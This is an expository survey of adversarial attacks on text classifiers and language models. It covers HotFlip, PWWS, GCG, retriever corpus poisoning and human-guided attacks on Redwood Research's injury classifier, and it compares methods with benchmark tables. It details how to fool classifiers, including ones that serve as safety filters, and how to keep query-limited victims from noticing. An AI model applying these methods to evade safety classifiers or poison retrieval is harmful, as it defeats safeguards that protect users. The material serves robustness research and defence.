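HotFlip treats insertions and deletions as runs of flips. Deleting the "o" from "actor" changes the fourth character to "r" and the fifth to padding, so it counts as two flips. An edit made of *N* flips is a vector of length √(2*N*), and HotFlip divides the edit's total score by that length so that long runs don't score higher just because they have more terms.

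To make several edits, Ebrahimi and colleagues replace the greedy choice in step 4 with a beam search, which keeps the *b* most promising altered texts at each stage. For each text, the search computes new gradients and adds the next edit's estimated effect to the running total. With a budget of *r* edits, this takes on the order of *br* forward passes and as many backward passes. Computing every loss exactly would multiply the number of forward passes by the length of the text and the size of the alphabet.

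With a beam size of 10 and a limit of 10% of characters edited, the attack fooled the news classifier on more than 90% of texts, even when the classifier's confidence in the wrong answer had to be at least 0.9. When that threshold was lowered to 0.5, the attack changed 4.18% of the characters on average. In one story about the centenary of Soweto, changing "mood" to "mooP" changed the classifier's prediction from "World" with 57% confidence to "Sci/Tech" with 95% confidence. The edits barely affected human readers, whose median accuracy was 87.49% on clean texts and 85.71% on altered ones.

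Finding word swaps that fooled a classifier was much harder. Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a convolutional network trained on film reviews from SST. They required each substitute to have the same part of speech as the original and an embedding with a cosine similarity above 0.8, and they excluded function words and other forms of the same word. Under these constraints, they found only 41 adversarial examples with one or two swaps, 2% of the reviews the classifier had labeled correctly. In one, replacing "good" with "terrific" in a comment about the film's name changed the predicted label of an otherwise scathing review.

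### What HotFlip misses

The count of 41 doesn't show whether better swaps were missing from the permitted list or whether the gradient overlooked them. The way to find out is to try every permitted edit, which Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, did for shallow convolutional networks. Synonyms came from a paraphrase database, and each character could change to one neighbouring key on the keyboard. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy:

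| Permitted edits | No attack | HotFlip | Every permitted edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, up to 3 synonyms | 84.8% | 71.3% | 69.8% |
| Film reviews, up to 3 typos | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% |
| News, up to 2 typos | 89.5% | 75.4% | 65.1% |

Among correctly classified texts that at least one permitted edit could cause to be misclassified, HotFlip succeeded on 90% with synonyms, 62% with typos in reviews and 58% with typos in news. The synonym result suggests that a low success rate at the word level can be due more to strict constraints on replacements than to a poor gradient estimate, although Huang and colleagues used a different list of substitutes from Ebrahimi and colleagues.

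HotFlip misses some adversarial examples because the search space is large. A review in this test had at most 5,136 altered versions with synonyms but up to 1.4 million with typos, and HotFlip examines only a few paths through them. It also missed an edit that a small search would have found. The classifier correctly labelled "you've seen them a million times" as negative, but changing "seen" to "sern" changed the prediction to positive. The sentence has 26 letters with one permitted typo each, so testing every single-typo version would have taken only 26 forward passes. HotFlip failed to change the prediction even though it could make up to three edits.

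Accuracy under HotFlip can only overstate accuracy against the worst permitted edit, as Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2020) explain in *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training*. The overstatement can be large when the classifier has trained on HotFlip's examples, because it can learn to resist the edits HotFlip chooses much better than it resists typos in general. In tests by Huang and colleagues, such training raised accuracy on reviews with typos from 36.5% to 74.9% under HotFlip, but only from 10.3% to 25.8% under exhaustive search.

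Manipulating a model's gradients can also mislead the attack. In *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (2020), one HotFlip swap changed 31.7% of an ordinary sentiment model's predictions. After the researchers manipulated the model's gradients, the attack usually wasted its first swap on the first token and needed two swaps to change a similar share.

### Long jumps and flat regions

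A first-order estimate assumes that the gradient stays the same from the old word to the new one. The move from "dull" to "slow" is 0.56 long, half the length of the embedding of "dull", so the gradient could change considerably along the way. The next term in the Taylor expansion is ½*c*‖δ‖², where δ is the move and *c* is the second derivative of *f* along its direction. If *c* were 3.84, this term would be +0.6 and would cancel the estimate. An estimate of zero is just as uncertain. If *c* were −5 along the move from "not" to "never", the second-order term would be −0.4, and the swap would help the attack despite its estimate of zero.

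*GlitchMiner* (2024), a method for finding tokens that a language model handles abnormally, searches only among tokens near the current one because the gradient approximation is most accurate there. An attacker who does the same may miss damaging words, since nearby replacements tend to have small effects and the more damaging ones may be further away, where the approximation is least reliable.

The estimate fails under saturation, where a word has pushed the output into a flat region. For example, min(*x*, 1) is flat at *x* = 3, so the estimated effect of every substitute is zero. That is correct for a substitute at *x* = 2, but one at *x* = 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. Deleting the word and running the classifier again would show its importance.

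Redundancy is harder to detect. Suppose a review calls a film "dreadful" and "unwatchable", and either word is enough for a negative verdict. Let *a* and *b* be 1 when the respective word is present and 0 when a harmless word has taken its place, with

*f* = 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)

The derivative with respect to *a* is 1 − *b*, and with respect to *b* it is 1 − *a*. At *a* = *b* = 1 both are zero, so neither word appears in a gradient map and every single-word swap has an estimated effect of zero, which is correct here. Removing "dreadful" leaves *f* = 1 − (1)(0) = 1, and removing "unwatchable" does the same. Their deletion scores are therefore also zero, even though removing both words lowers *f* to 0.

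Once "dreadful" is gone, the derivative for "unwatchable" jumps from 0 to 1, and the next swap is easy to find. The first swap is harder to find because it looks no better than a useless edit. A greedy search has no basis for choosing it, and a beam search will keep it only by luck or if the beam is wide enough to hold many ties. Testing pairs of edits would find the solution but would take many more tests, since a 20-word text with ten substitutes per word has 200 single swaps and 19,000 double ones.

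Real classifiers are seldom perfectly flat, but near-redundancy causes almost the same problem. At *a* = *b* = 0.9, *f* is 0.99. Setting either word to 0 lowers *f* by 0.09, as the gradient correctly predicts. The two estimates add up to 0.18, but removing both words lowers *f* by 0.99. In the fully redundant case, integrated gradients from a baseline of (0, 0) would give each word a score of 0.5, because the path passes through points where *f* is still sensitive to both words. An attacker could learn from these scores that both words contribute, but not which substitutes to use.

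### Checking a shortlist

The usual remedy for bad estimates is to use them only to shortlist candidates, then run the classifier on each one and keep the most damaging. *Greedy Coordinate Gradient* (GCG), a well-known 2023 attack on language models, uses HotFlip's estimate this way, and the practice is still standard. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) tests the robustness of language models with an attack that picks positions at random instead of from a saliency map. At each position, the attack uses the gradient only to shortlist the 50 replacement tokens with the largest estimated increase in loss, then evaluates them directly.

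Meng and Wattenhofer (2020), in *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, separated the two decisions in another way. They chose the position by a deletion score, the fall in the true class's probability when an unknown-word token replaces the word. To choose the synonym, they ran the network's encoder on the text with each candidate in place and measured how far the text's vector moved towards the nearest point on the decision boundary. If even the best synonym moved the vector away from that point, the attack left the word unchanged and went on to the next, so an important word with no useful substitute only added computation. The attack succeeded on 96% of film reviews against a convolutional network and 99% against a recurrent one.

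An attack's search procedure can matter as much as what it estimates. *Text Counterfactuals via Latent Optimization and Shapley-Guided Search* (2021) compared HotFlip under its original settings with a version that had tuned parameters and a tuned search procedure. The tuned version did much better, although both relied on first-order estimates.

Forward passes correct the errors caused by curvature and saturation, but only for words on the shortlist, so they miss any damaging word whose poor estimate kept it off. They also don't help with redundancy, because a forward pass on a single swap only shows that the swap has no effect.

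### How good the estimates are in transformers

The necessary length of the shortlist depends on how closely the estimates match the true changes. Su, Nakov and Cardie (2024) measured this in *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* for dense retrievers, which turn queries and passages into vectors and return the passages that best match a query. The attacker plants a passage and swaps its tokens until it matches as many queries as possible. The gradient identified the best swap 9% of the time and came within the top ten 58% of the time. An attacker who made the top-ranked swap without checking it would therefore usually miss a better one, but a modest shortlist has a good chance of containing a swap close to the best.

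Su and colleagues also concluded that good swaps are concentrated at the top of the gradient's ranking. With 30 tokens in the passage and enough computation to check 150 candidates, their method therefore took the top five at each position, while their version of HotFlip took all 150 from one randomly chosen position. Against one retriever, a single planted passage produced by their method reached the top 20 results for 80.92% of test queries on one dataset and 65.68% on another, both well above HotFlip's rates.

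Results for a larger model are less encouraging. In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) searched for prompts that strongly activate chosen directions in the internal vectors of Gemma 2 2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters. They sampled swaps from the 1,024 tokens that GCG's estimate ranked highest. A token near the top of that list was hardly more likely to improve the prompt than one near the bottom, although the largest improvements were concentrated near the top. When they sampled from the whole vocabulary instead, better-ranked tokens did produce more improvements. The estimate could therefore separate promising tokens from poor ones, but it was noisy among the promising ones. It also systematically undervalued some useful tokens, mostly punctuation and formatting.

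This task may be harder than attacking a classifier because some of the directions respond to only a single token, whereas many different words can shift a sentiment score. Cardoso and colleagues compare such a token to a needle in a haystack.

*Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought* (2026) reports a much closer fit for a different kind of change. The researchers scaled down one token's internal vector at one layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, and measured the fall in the log probability of the answer to a maths problem. The median fall was within about 10% of the first-order prediction. They tested only eight chains of reasoning and only the quarter of token-and-layer combinations with the largest effects, and a median can hide large individual errors. Scaling down a vector also keeps its direction, which swapping a word usually changes. The result shows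 that a transformer can be close to linear over some fairly large changes to a vector, but not that it is close to linear when one word replaces another.

Xu and colleagues provide the most direct evidence for transformer classifiers. They tested whether putting each word in BERT's vocabulary somewhere in a correctly classified text could change the predicted class. Testing every combination took 197 GPU-hours for news and 115 for film reviews. In 90.9% of text–word pairs in the news data and 83.8% in the reviews, no placement of the word changed the prediction.

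The faster method sorts the possible swaps by the replacement estimate and runs the classifier on each in turn until a set number in a row have failed. It then tries words that have already worked on other texts of the same class. With this method the two figures were 91.5% and 86.4%, so it found roughly 93% of the successful pairs for news and 84% for reviews. The gradient doesn't account for all of these successes, because the second stage doesn't use it to choose words. A swap also counts as a success whatever it does to the meaning. Replacing "good" with "bad" counts, although it ought to change the prediction, so the results show how well the estimate predicts the classifier's behaviour rather than how many adversarial examples it yields.

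Unusually, the method first replaces the original word with a mask token, then uses the gradient there to estimate the effect of moving from the mask to each new word. For the same computing time, this came closer to the exhaustive result than using the gradient at the original word. Xu and colleagues don't explain why, but masking may remove a word that has saturated the output, so that the gradient is no longer close to zero. Masking wouldn't help with redundancy, because the derivative at a masked "dreadful" is still zero if "unwatchable" remains in the review.

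Masking requires a separate forward and backward pass for each position, or 43 for a news text of average length, while the ordinary estimate requires only one. Xu and colleagues went back to using the gradient at the original word when they needed many altered texts to train a more robust classifier.

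## Ranking words in automated attacks

HotFlip uses the gradient to choose a word and its replacement together. Most automated attacks choose them separately. They give every word in the text an importance score, then test replacements on the victim classifier in descending order of score. The score only has to determine which words the attack tries first, so a rough one may be good enough.

### The ranked greedy attack

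The standard version has five steps:

1. Score each word in the text for importance.
2. Sort the words, with the most important first.
3. At the top word, run the victim on every permitted substitute and keep the one that lowers the probability of the true class most.
4. Stop if the predicted class has changed. Otherwise keep the edit and move to the next word.
5. Give up when the list runs out.

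Instead of ranking words, an attack can run a full greedy search, which tests every substitute at every position before each edit. With *W* words and *T* substitutes for each, the first round takes *WT* queries, the second (*W* − 1)*T*, and so on, for a total of up to *TW*(*W* + 1)/2. A ranked attack tests each position once, which takes at most *WT* queries plus the computation for the ranking. The number of queries therefore grows as *W*²*T* for the full search and *WT* for the ranked attack.

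Full greedy search tests at most 550 of the 26 billion altered versions of the line about Philip Glass, and a ranked attack tests at most 100. For a 200-word review, the limits are 201,000 and 2,000.

However, because the attack fixes the order before it tests any substitute, a bad ranking leads to unnecessary edits as well as wasted queries. In "plot not dull", ranking by gradient magnitude puts "dull" last, although swapping it for "slow" was the only permitted edit with any estimated effect. If the attack keeps the best substitute at each position however little it helps, it ends with "story never slow", when "plot not slow" would have been enough.

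### Deletion scores and "word saliency"

Many attack papers rank words without a gradient. They remove a word, run the victim again and record the fall in the probability of the true class. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, replace the word with an unknown-word token and define

*S*ᵢ = *P*(*y* | *x*) − *P*(*y* | *x* with word *i* unknown)

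where *y* is the true class. They call this quantity "word saliency", a term that persists in later attacks such as *A Modified Word Saliency-Based Adversarial Attack on Text Classification Models* (2024). It is a deletion score, and a reader who takes it for a gradient will misunderstand what the attack needs, which is the victim's probabilities and one query per word rather than access to the weights.

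A deletion score measures the actual effect of removing a word, so it can detect the influence of a word that has saturated the output, where the gradient is close to zero. It is also signed, so a word that counts against the true class ranks last. The gradient's length measures how sensitive the output is to small changes to the word's embedding, whether the word currently supports the true class or counts against it. That arguably suits an attacker better, since the attacker plans to change the word and may not care what it contributes now. However, neither score accounts for the available substitutes.

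TextFooler, one of the best-known synonym attacks, scores a word by deleting it. According to *Explain2Attack* (2020), TextFooler also ranks a word higher if deleting it changes the predicted class. *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018) introduced DeepWordBug, which uses the target model's outputs to score tokens and then makes small spelling changes to the top ones. It cut accuracy by an average of 68% for a word-level LSTM and 48% for a character-level convolutional network.

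Ren and colleagues' own attack, PWWS, goes further than a deletion score. It first finds the best substitute for every word and measures the fall in probability Δ*P*ᵢ that this substitute causes by itself. It then sorts the words by

*H*ᵢ = softmax(*S*)ᵢ · Δ*P*ᵢ

Probability weighted word saliency (PWWS) ranks words mostly by how much the best permitted swap lowers the probability of the correct class. Saliency has little effect on the product because the ratio of two words' softmax weights is *e* raised to the difference between their saliencies. Suppose one word has a saliency of 0.40 and a best swap that lowers that probability by 0.05, and another has a saliency of 0.05 and a best swap that lowers it by 0.10. The first word is eight times as salient, but its weight is only 1.42 times as large, so the second word ranks higher.

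The results suggest that ranking words by saliency helps little unless the ranking also accounts for the effect of each substitution. On film reviews, replacing words in reading order reduced a convolutional network's accuracy to 10.00%, compared with 9.64% when words were sorted by *S* and 5.50% with PWWS. Across six pairings of model and dataset, sorting by *S* lowered accuracy more than reading order in three, less in two and equally in one, while PWWS lowered it most in all six. The comparison isn't quite even, because PWWS could also swap names of people, places and organisations for others of the same type, while the baselines drew their substitutes from WordNet.

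### Early attacks that used gradients

The earliest gradient attacks on text used the gradient for purposes other than ranking. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, attacked an LSTM that classified film reviews. Their algorithm picks a word by a rule they don't specify and computes the derivative of the output with respect to each entry of the word's embedding. It then looks for the dictionary word whose embedding differs from the original word's in the directions that best match the signs of those derivatives.

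The attack fooled the LSTM on all 2,000 training reviews, changing an average of 9.18 words in reviews that averaged 71.06 words. The edits did not have to preserve meaning or grammar, and one successful edit turned "I wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night" into "Excellent wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night". Before the attack, the LSTM classified every training review correctly but only 78.21% of test reviews, so the training reviews may not have been typical texts to attack.

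Liang, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Text Classification Can be Fooled*, used gradient magnitudes to find important phrases, which people then used to craft the edits. Their black-box version allowed an early comparison with deletion, as it replaced each word in turn with the same number of spaces and recorded the change in the output. About 80% of the phrases picked out as typical of a class were the same for both methods. Only the gradient found "disappointed" and "terrible" in product reviews, and only blanking found "beautiful" and "charming" in film reviews, but all four words worked in attacks.

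This overlap is limited evidence that the two methods rank words within a text similarly, because the phrases compared were the most frequent ones over a whole training set. Two methods can agree on those phrases and still order the words of a single text differently. Liang and colleagues add that the methods often picked the same phrases for single texts, but they give no figure. The gradient also saved no time, taking 116 hours on their largest dataset, compared with 107 for blanking.

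TextBugger, another early attack, has a white-box version that ranks words by derivatives and a black-box version that uses the classifier's outputs. *Towards a Robust Deep Neural Network in Texts* (2019) notes that TextBugger's published results on IMDB come from the white-box version. They are therefore not directly comparable with the results of a black-box attack, which has no access to the classifier's derivatives.

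*Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization* (Lei, Wu and colleagues, 2018) makes a theoretical case for ranking words by gradient magnitude. It treats an attack as the choice of a set of words to replace, and the value of a set is the most damage that replacing those words can do. If an extra word adds less to a larger set than to a smaller set within it, the function is submodular, and full greedy search achieves at least 1 − 1/*e*, about 63%, of the best possible damage for the same number of words. To make the search faster, the paper uses the gradient's magnitude to guide it, an idea borrowed from the Gauss–Southwell rule in continuous optimisation, which always updates the coordinate with the largest derivative.

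They prove submodularity for two simple kinds of network, a convolutional one without dropout or softmax layers and a recurrent one with one-dimensional hidden units. The review that calls a film both "dreadful" and "unwatchable" breaks the condition, because the second replacement adds more than the first. Yoo and colleagues nevertheless suggest that attacks on transformers may be approximately submodular, and their results are consistent with this. When they attacked BERT on Yelp reviews with HowNet substitutes, greedy search succeeded on 93.2% of texts, and beam search with eight candidates kept at a time raised this only to 95.6%.

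### Rankings compared under the same constraints

Papers that propose a new ranking often change the permitted substitutes too, as Ren and colleagues did, so a higher success rate may have nothing to do with the ranking. Yoo and colleagues compared rankings while holding everything else constant, and included a random order alongside the usual ones. They used three sources of substitutes to attack BERT and an LSTM on Yelp reviews and on MR, a dataset of much shorter film reviews, and to attack BERT alone on SNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

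The table gives the success rate in per cent, with the average number of queries in brackets.

| Victim and data | Substitutes | Random | Gradient | Unknown token | PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Yelp | Embedding | 29.9 (61) | 33.2 (55) | 33.2 (187) | 35.3 (259) |
| BERT, Yelp | HowNet | 72.3 (279) | 77.6 (189) | 92.3 (344) | 95.1 (1,300) |
| BERT, Yelp | WordNet | 53.9 (118) | 53.7 (94) | 55.3 (232) | 58.2 (395) |
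| BERT, MR | Embedding | 17.6 (12) | 19.8 (14) | 17.8 (28) | 21.0 (41) |
| BERT, MR | HowNet | 48.8 (49) | 56.6 (46) | 53.6 (58) | 73.6 (205) |
| BERT, MR | WordNet | 53.4 (24) | 53.4 (24) | 55.6 (40) | 58.2 (71) |
| BERT, SNLI | Embedding | 18.3 (5) | 18.8 (5) | 19.3 (22) | 19.8 (26) |
| BERT, SNLI | HowNet | 82.6 (30) | 68.4 (25) | 85.1 (47) | 86.9 (116) |
| BERT, SNLI | WordNet | 46.2 (11) | 46.9 (10) | 47.3 (30) | 49.1 (42) |
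| LSTM, Yelp | Embedding | 47.4 (57) | 49.3 (56) | 49.3 (133) | 51.2 (247) |
| LSTM, Yelp | HowNet | 88.3 (217) | 90.0 (215) | 95.2 (222) | 97.3 (1,212) |
| LSTM, Yelp | WordNet | 74.6 (98) | 75.3 (97) | 75.8 (204) | 77.8 (361) |
| LSTM, MR | Embedding | 34.4 (11) | 35.4 (10) | 35.8 (27) | 37.6 (40) |
| LSTM, MR | HowNet | 68.0 (40) | 76.6 (36) | 81.0 (51) | 86.2 (203) |
| LSTM, MR | WordNet | 71.8 (22) | 72.8 (18) | 72.0 (36) | 73.4 (68) |

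Deleting the word outright gave success rates within 1.6 points of the unknown-token ranking in every row.

Gradient ranking needs few queries and sometimes works as well as ranking by deletion score. On Yelp with embedding neighbours, attacks using either ranking fooled BERT on 33.2% of texts, and the gradient attack needed less than a third as many queries. With HowNet, the gradient attack's success rate was almost 15 percentage points lower than the deletion attack's, and with WordNet it was no better than with a random order.

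Gradient ranking beat random order in 12 of the 15 rows, tied in one and lost in two, with an average lead of 1.4 points across all 15. The unknown-token ranking beat random order in every row, by an average of 4.1 points. Many of the individual gaps are too small to mean much. Yoo and colleagues attacked 1,000 texts each from Yelp and SNLI and 500 from MR, so a gap of 0.2 points on Yelp is about two reviews.

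Random order does this well because the attack still tests every permitted substitute at each position and keeps the most damaging one. Without other limits, it would eventually reach every useful word. The order affects success mainly because each edit makes the text less similar to the original, and the similarity score has to stay at or above 0.9. Edits that achieve little can bring the score down to that limit before the attack reaches a useful word.

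The paper's pseudocode also ends the search at the first word with no permitted substitute, although the prose describes a search through all the words. If the program followed the pseudocode, a name or number near the top of the ranking could end the attack after few or no substitutions.

The word ranking also matters less when few swaps are permitted. On SNLI with embedding neighbours, full greedy search averaged only seven queries per success. It tests every permitted swap in its first round, so these texts can't have had more than a handful of permitted swaps each. The success rates of all the rankings lie between 18.3% and 19.8%. HowNet permits many more swaps, and the rankings differ most there.

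The strangest result is on SNLI with HowNet, where attacks using gradient ranking succeeded 14 percentage points less often than attacks using random order. The paper doesn't explain the gap, which is far too large to be chance. It shows that gradient ranking can be worse than random order on a particular task.

The LSTM results are less erratic, with the gradient beating random order in all six rows, by 0.7 to 8.6 points, and never falling more than 5.2 points behind the unknown-token ranking. In the planted-token tests, by contrast, gradient lengths were nearly perfect on BERT and much less reliable on the LSTM. A word the model relies on is evidently not always one where a permitted swap does damage, since its synonyms may all have the same effect on the classifier.

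PWWS fits this explanation, since it is the only one of these rankings that takes the substitutes into account, and it beat both the gradient and unknown-token rankings in all 15 comparisons. On MR with HowNet, it beat the unknown-token ranking by 20 points. But PWWS tests every swap before making one, and on the short texts of MR and SNLI it used more queries than full greedy search in eight of nine cases. Full greedy search also succeeded more often, by about 1.5 points on average across the 15 comparisons, so there is little reason to prefer PWWS on short texts.

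Besides success rates, Yoo and colleagues measured the share of words that each method changed, using only texts that every method had attacked successfully. On BERT, gradient ranking changed fewer words than random order with every dataset and source of substitutes. On Yelp with HowNet, it changed 5.58% of words, compared with 7.46% for random order, 4.73% for the unknown token, 3.11% for PWWS and 2.52% for full greedy search. The gradient order therefore helps identify where swaps will work, but the benefit is often fewer changed words rather than more successful attacks.

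### What the query counts leave out

The average query counts in brackets cover only successful attacks. Where gradient ranking succeeded on fewer texts, those texts were presumably easier to attack, so its average of 189 queries on Yelp with HowNet, compared with 344 for unknown-token ranking, may overstate how many queries it saves.

The query counts also appear to leave out the gradient computation. The benchmark ran on the TextAttack software package, whose current code tests altered texts through a function named get_goal_results. The deletion rankings call that function, but the gradient ranking bypasses it and gets the gradient directly from the victim model. TextAttack's *Goal Functions API Reference* shows that the query limit is applied inside get_goal_results. If the 2020 version worked the same way, computing the gradient ranking counted as zero queries.

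The omission makes little difference on long texts. A forward and backward pass together take about as much computation as three forward passes, so including them would raise the count from 55 queries to the equivalent of 58. On SNLI with embedding neighbours, the count would rise from 5 to 8, still well below the 22 for the unknown token.

When a word has several pieces, TextAttack's current code averages their gradient vectors and scores the word by the L1 norm of the average. Opposite gradients can cancel, so a word can score close to zero even if the output is sensitive to every piece. The benchmark tests only one way of reducing gradients to a score, and another might have ranked the words better or worse.

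The gradient's efficiency matters more when the query budget is tight. Deletion rankings use one query per word before trying any substitutes, so both gradient and random order are ahead for the first few queries. Deletion rankings overtake random order at all but the smallest budgets. Yoo and colleagues recommend ranked attacks for texts longer than a few sentences and beam search for shorter ones, where the extra queries are manageable.

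### Gradient rankings for training

Speed matters most when someone needs many adversarial texts, for example to train a classifier on them. Yoo and Qi (2021) designed the A2T attack for this purpose in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*. It scores each word by the L1 norm of the gradient of the training loss, averaging over the word's subword pieces, and replaces words with their neighbours in embedding space.

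Switching TextFooler's ranking from deletion to the gradient, with the rest of the attack unchanged, cut the time to attack BERT on 1,000 IMDB reviews from 17,268 seconds to 8,760. A2T also uses a smaller network than TextFooler's to check whether two sentences mean the same thing, which brought the time down to 5,988 seconds.

Yoo and Qi give no success rates for the timing test. They cite the 2020 benchmark instead, which they say shows that gradient ranking is competitive with deletion. That is fair for embedding neighbours, the substitutes A2T uses. With these, gradient ranking was never more than 0.5 points behind the unknown token in the benchmark, whereas with HowNet it was far behind in some cases. Failed attacks also matter less in training, because A2T moves on to another text when an attack fails and stops once it has adversarial versions of 20% of the training set.

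Training on A2T's examples made the classifiers harder to fool. On texts that had fooled an ordinarily trained BERT, the retrained model's accuracy was over 70% for IMDB and Yelp. This figure overstates the improvement, because the ordinary model scores zero on these texts by definition and the edits weren't aimed at the retrained model. New attacks on the retrained models are a better test. Training with an attack cut that attack's success rate by up to 70%, and it also reduced the success of a variant that takes its substitutes from a masked language model.

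### Newer rankings and newer models

Later attacks have tried scores that take more computation. Fazla and colleagues compared two ways to rank words in BeamAttack, their beam-search attack. They used LIME and a deletion score, which is the drop in the true class's logit when a mask token replaces the word. They also reduced the number of altered copies of each text that LIME uses from the usual 5,000 to 500, which made little difference on shorter texts.

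Against transformer victims, LIME gave better results on only two of the five tasks, fact-checking and hyperpartisan news, and it needed many more queries. It may have helped because it removes several words at a time, so it can detect that two words matter together, which removing words one at a time cannot. The attack already succeeded on nearly every text, so a better ranking could raise the success rate only slightly.

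Attacks still use gradient rankings when the attacker has the model's weights. *One Word is Enough* (2026) applies a gradient-based strategy to search engines' ranking models, altering a document by a single word to change its place in the results. Success rates were around 50%, and the altered documents were over 97% similar to the originals. The paper leaves rankers built on large language models, and models whose weights are hidden, for future work. *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (2025) compares gradient ranking with other rankings, but for defenders trying to find words that an attack has already changed.

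The controlled results for attacks come from an older generation of models. The benchmark attacked an LSTM and BERT. BeamAttack was tested on a bidirectional LSTM, BERT and RoBERTa, and its comparison included no gradient ranking. The same order of methods may not hold for a classifier built on a model with billions of parameters. In the verb-agreement test, the gradient's length worked well on BERT but was hardly better than chance on Llama. Deletion scores are less sensitive to a change of architecture because they measure how the victim responds when a word is removed. They can still mislead if the victim responds oddly to incomplete text.

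### Attacking without the weights

An attacker who can see the victim model's probabilities can use deletion scores without lowering the attack's success rate, judging by the benchmark. However, Cheng, Luo and colleagues point out in *Strongly concealed adversarial attack against text classification models with limited queries* that the number of queries grows in proportion to the length of the text, which makes the method hard to use when the victim limits queries. Ranking the words in a 500-word article takes 500 queries before the attack has tried a single substitute, and a service that watches for repeated near-identical submissions might well notice.

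If the victim model returns only a label, nearly every word gets a deletion score of zero, because removing one word seldom changes the label. Removing many words at once, as LIME does, changes the label more often, and the attacker can estimate from many such trials which words were responsible.

The other option is to use a surrogate model, which the attacker controls, in place of the victim. Papernot and colleagues describe the usual method, which came from work on other kinds of classifier. The attacker queries the victim for labels, trains a surrogate on them, uses the surrogate's gradients to craft adversarial inputs, and relies on many of these inputs also fooling the victim. Papernot and colleagues left adapting this method to recurrent networks for later work. Liang and colleagues suggested the same method for text.

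A ranked attack requires less of the surrogate, which only needs to supply the order of the words. The attacker can compute a gradient or deletion ranking on the surrogate without querying the victim, then test the substitutes on the victim. *Explain2Attack* similarly learns word importance scores from a different domain instead of querying the victim for them.

The random-order results give a rough idea of the risk in using a surrogate's ranking. If that ranking were no better than chance, the attack would still have succeeded on 72.3% of Yelp reviews with HowNet substitutes, against 92.3% with deletion scores from the victim. With WordNet the difference would have been 1.4 points. A ranking that puts useful words late would do worse than random order, as the gradient did on SNLI with BERT's own weights. An attacker with spare queries could check for this by also trying a few texts in random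 order.

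## Saliency as a guide for human attackers

An automated attack can check that the classifier's answer has changed, but it has to assume that the correct answer has not. A person can judge whether the correct answer has changed by reading the edited text, but needs far more time per text. Researchers have therefore tried to speed up human attackers by showing them which words the classifier is sensitive to.

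Human attackers are hardest to replace when nobody can write down a rule for the label. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) looked for passages of fiction that described an injury but that a classifier judged harmless. They tried several automated attacks, which had the same problem. As Ziegler explained to Filan in the podcast interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, a program can lower the classifier's score, but a person still has to judge whether the edited passage still describes an injury.

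### The injury classifier

The project came from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that wanted to study systems in which a single failure could be catastrophic. It used injuries as a stand-in for catastrophes. A language model read three sentences of fan fiction and wrote a fourth. A classifier then estimated the probability that the new sentence introduced an injury or revealed that an earlier one was worse than it had seemed. Illness, death and anything at least as bad as a bruise or a cut counted as injuries. If the classifier rejected the sentence, the language model kept writing new ones until one passed.

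The classifier was a version of DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, with 304 million parameters. Contractors labelled about 10% of the 166,210 passages in its initial training set as containing a new injury. Other contractors then attacked the classifier by writing passages from scratch on a web page that displayed its score. They could submit a passage if it scored below 0.05 and they believed it described an injury. The team added 1,492 of these passages to the training data, along with 12,514 paraphrases by GPT-3. People found the retrained classifier harder to fool, so the team built a rewriting tool.

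Each rewriting task began with a passage that described an injury, and the contractor had to bring its classifier score below 0.05 while keeping the injury. The tool highlighted in yellow the tokens with the largest gradient magnitude. Clicking on a token opened a menu of replacements, and clicking between two tokens offered insertions. A second model, trained to fill in blanks, proposed tokens that fitted the context, and the menu sorted them by how much each would lower the score. In a fight scene that began with a score of 0.68, the menu for "sword" included "katana", "scythe" and "hammer".

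This is much like a ranked attack in which a person chooses the edits. The gradient highlights words to edit, and the person's judgment replaces the similarity thresholds used in attacks such as TextFooler. The menu shows the classifier's actual response to each substitute rather than a first-order estimate, so a misleading highlight wastes only a click and a few seconds of reading. A missing highlight may matter more, since the contractor might never open the menu for a word that has a damaging substitute.

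Ziegler and colleagues published a log of one attack, on a classifier trained with the hand-written examples. The original passage, in which a character expects to search "over a hundred bodies" in one building, scored 0.67. Substitutions from the menu and a few edits by hand lowered the score to 0.066. The attacker then added a clause by hand, and the score rose to 0.11. More substitutions lowered it to 0.0059, another edit by hand raised it to 0.072, and the final version, reached 23 minutes after the start, scored 0.002. The changes included describing the bodies as "mummified" and "rotting". The lower score may have been partly justified, since mummified bodies suggest old deaths rather than new ones.

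Contractors did not always judge their own rewrites reliably, so the team had other people label each one. At first, the labellers found an injury in 40% of the rewrites, found none in 30% and were unsure about the rest. After the contractors received feedback, the share with an injury rose to 70%, but many of those were still borderline. In one, a man who had just been in a sword fight looked at his trouser leg as the fabric "darkened from inside". The sentence implies bleeding without mentioning blood or a wound.

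### Time saved by the tools

The final version of the paper compares how long contractors took to produce a successful adversarial example with and without the tools:

| Classifier | With tools | Without tools | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 13 minutes | 20 minutes | 1.5 times |
| After adversarial training | 26 minutes | 44 minutes | 1.7 times |

The baseline classifier was trained on no adversarial examples, while the other was trained on the hand-written passages, the paraphrases and 4,904 rewrites made with the tools. This adversarial training roughly doubled the time an attack took, with or without the tools.

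For the attacks with tools, the researchers divided the total time spent rewriting, including failed attempts, by the number of successes. They gave each contractor a randomly chosen classifier each day without revealing which it was. Two other contractors checked each rewrite for an injury, and a third settled disagreements. The rewrites also had to meet a stricter standard than those collected for training, with scores below the thresholds the classifiers would use as filters, about 0.002. The interface rescaled the scores so that contractors still saw a target of 0.05.

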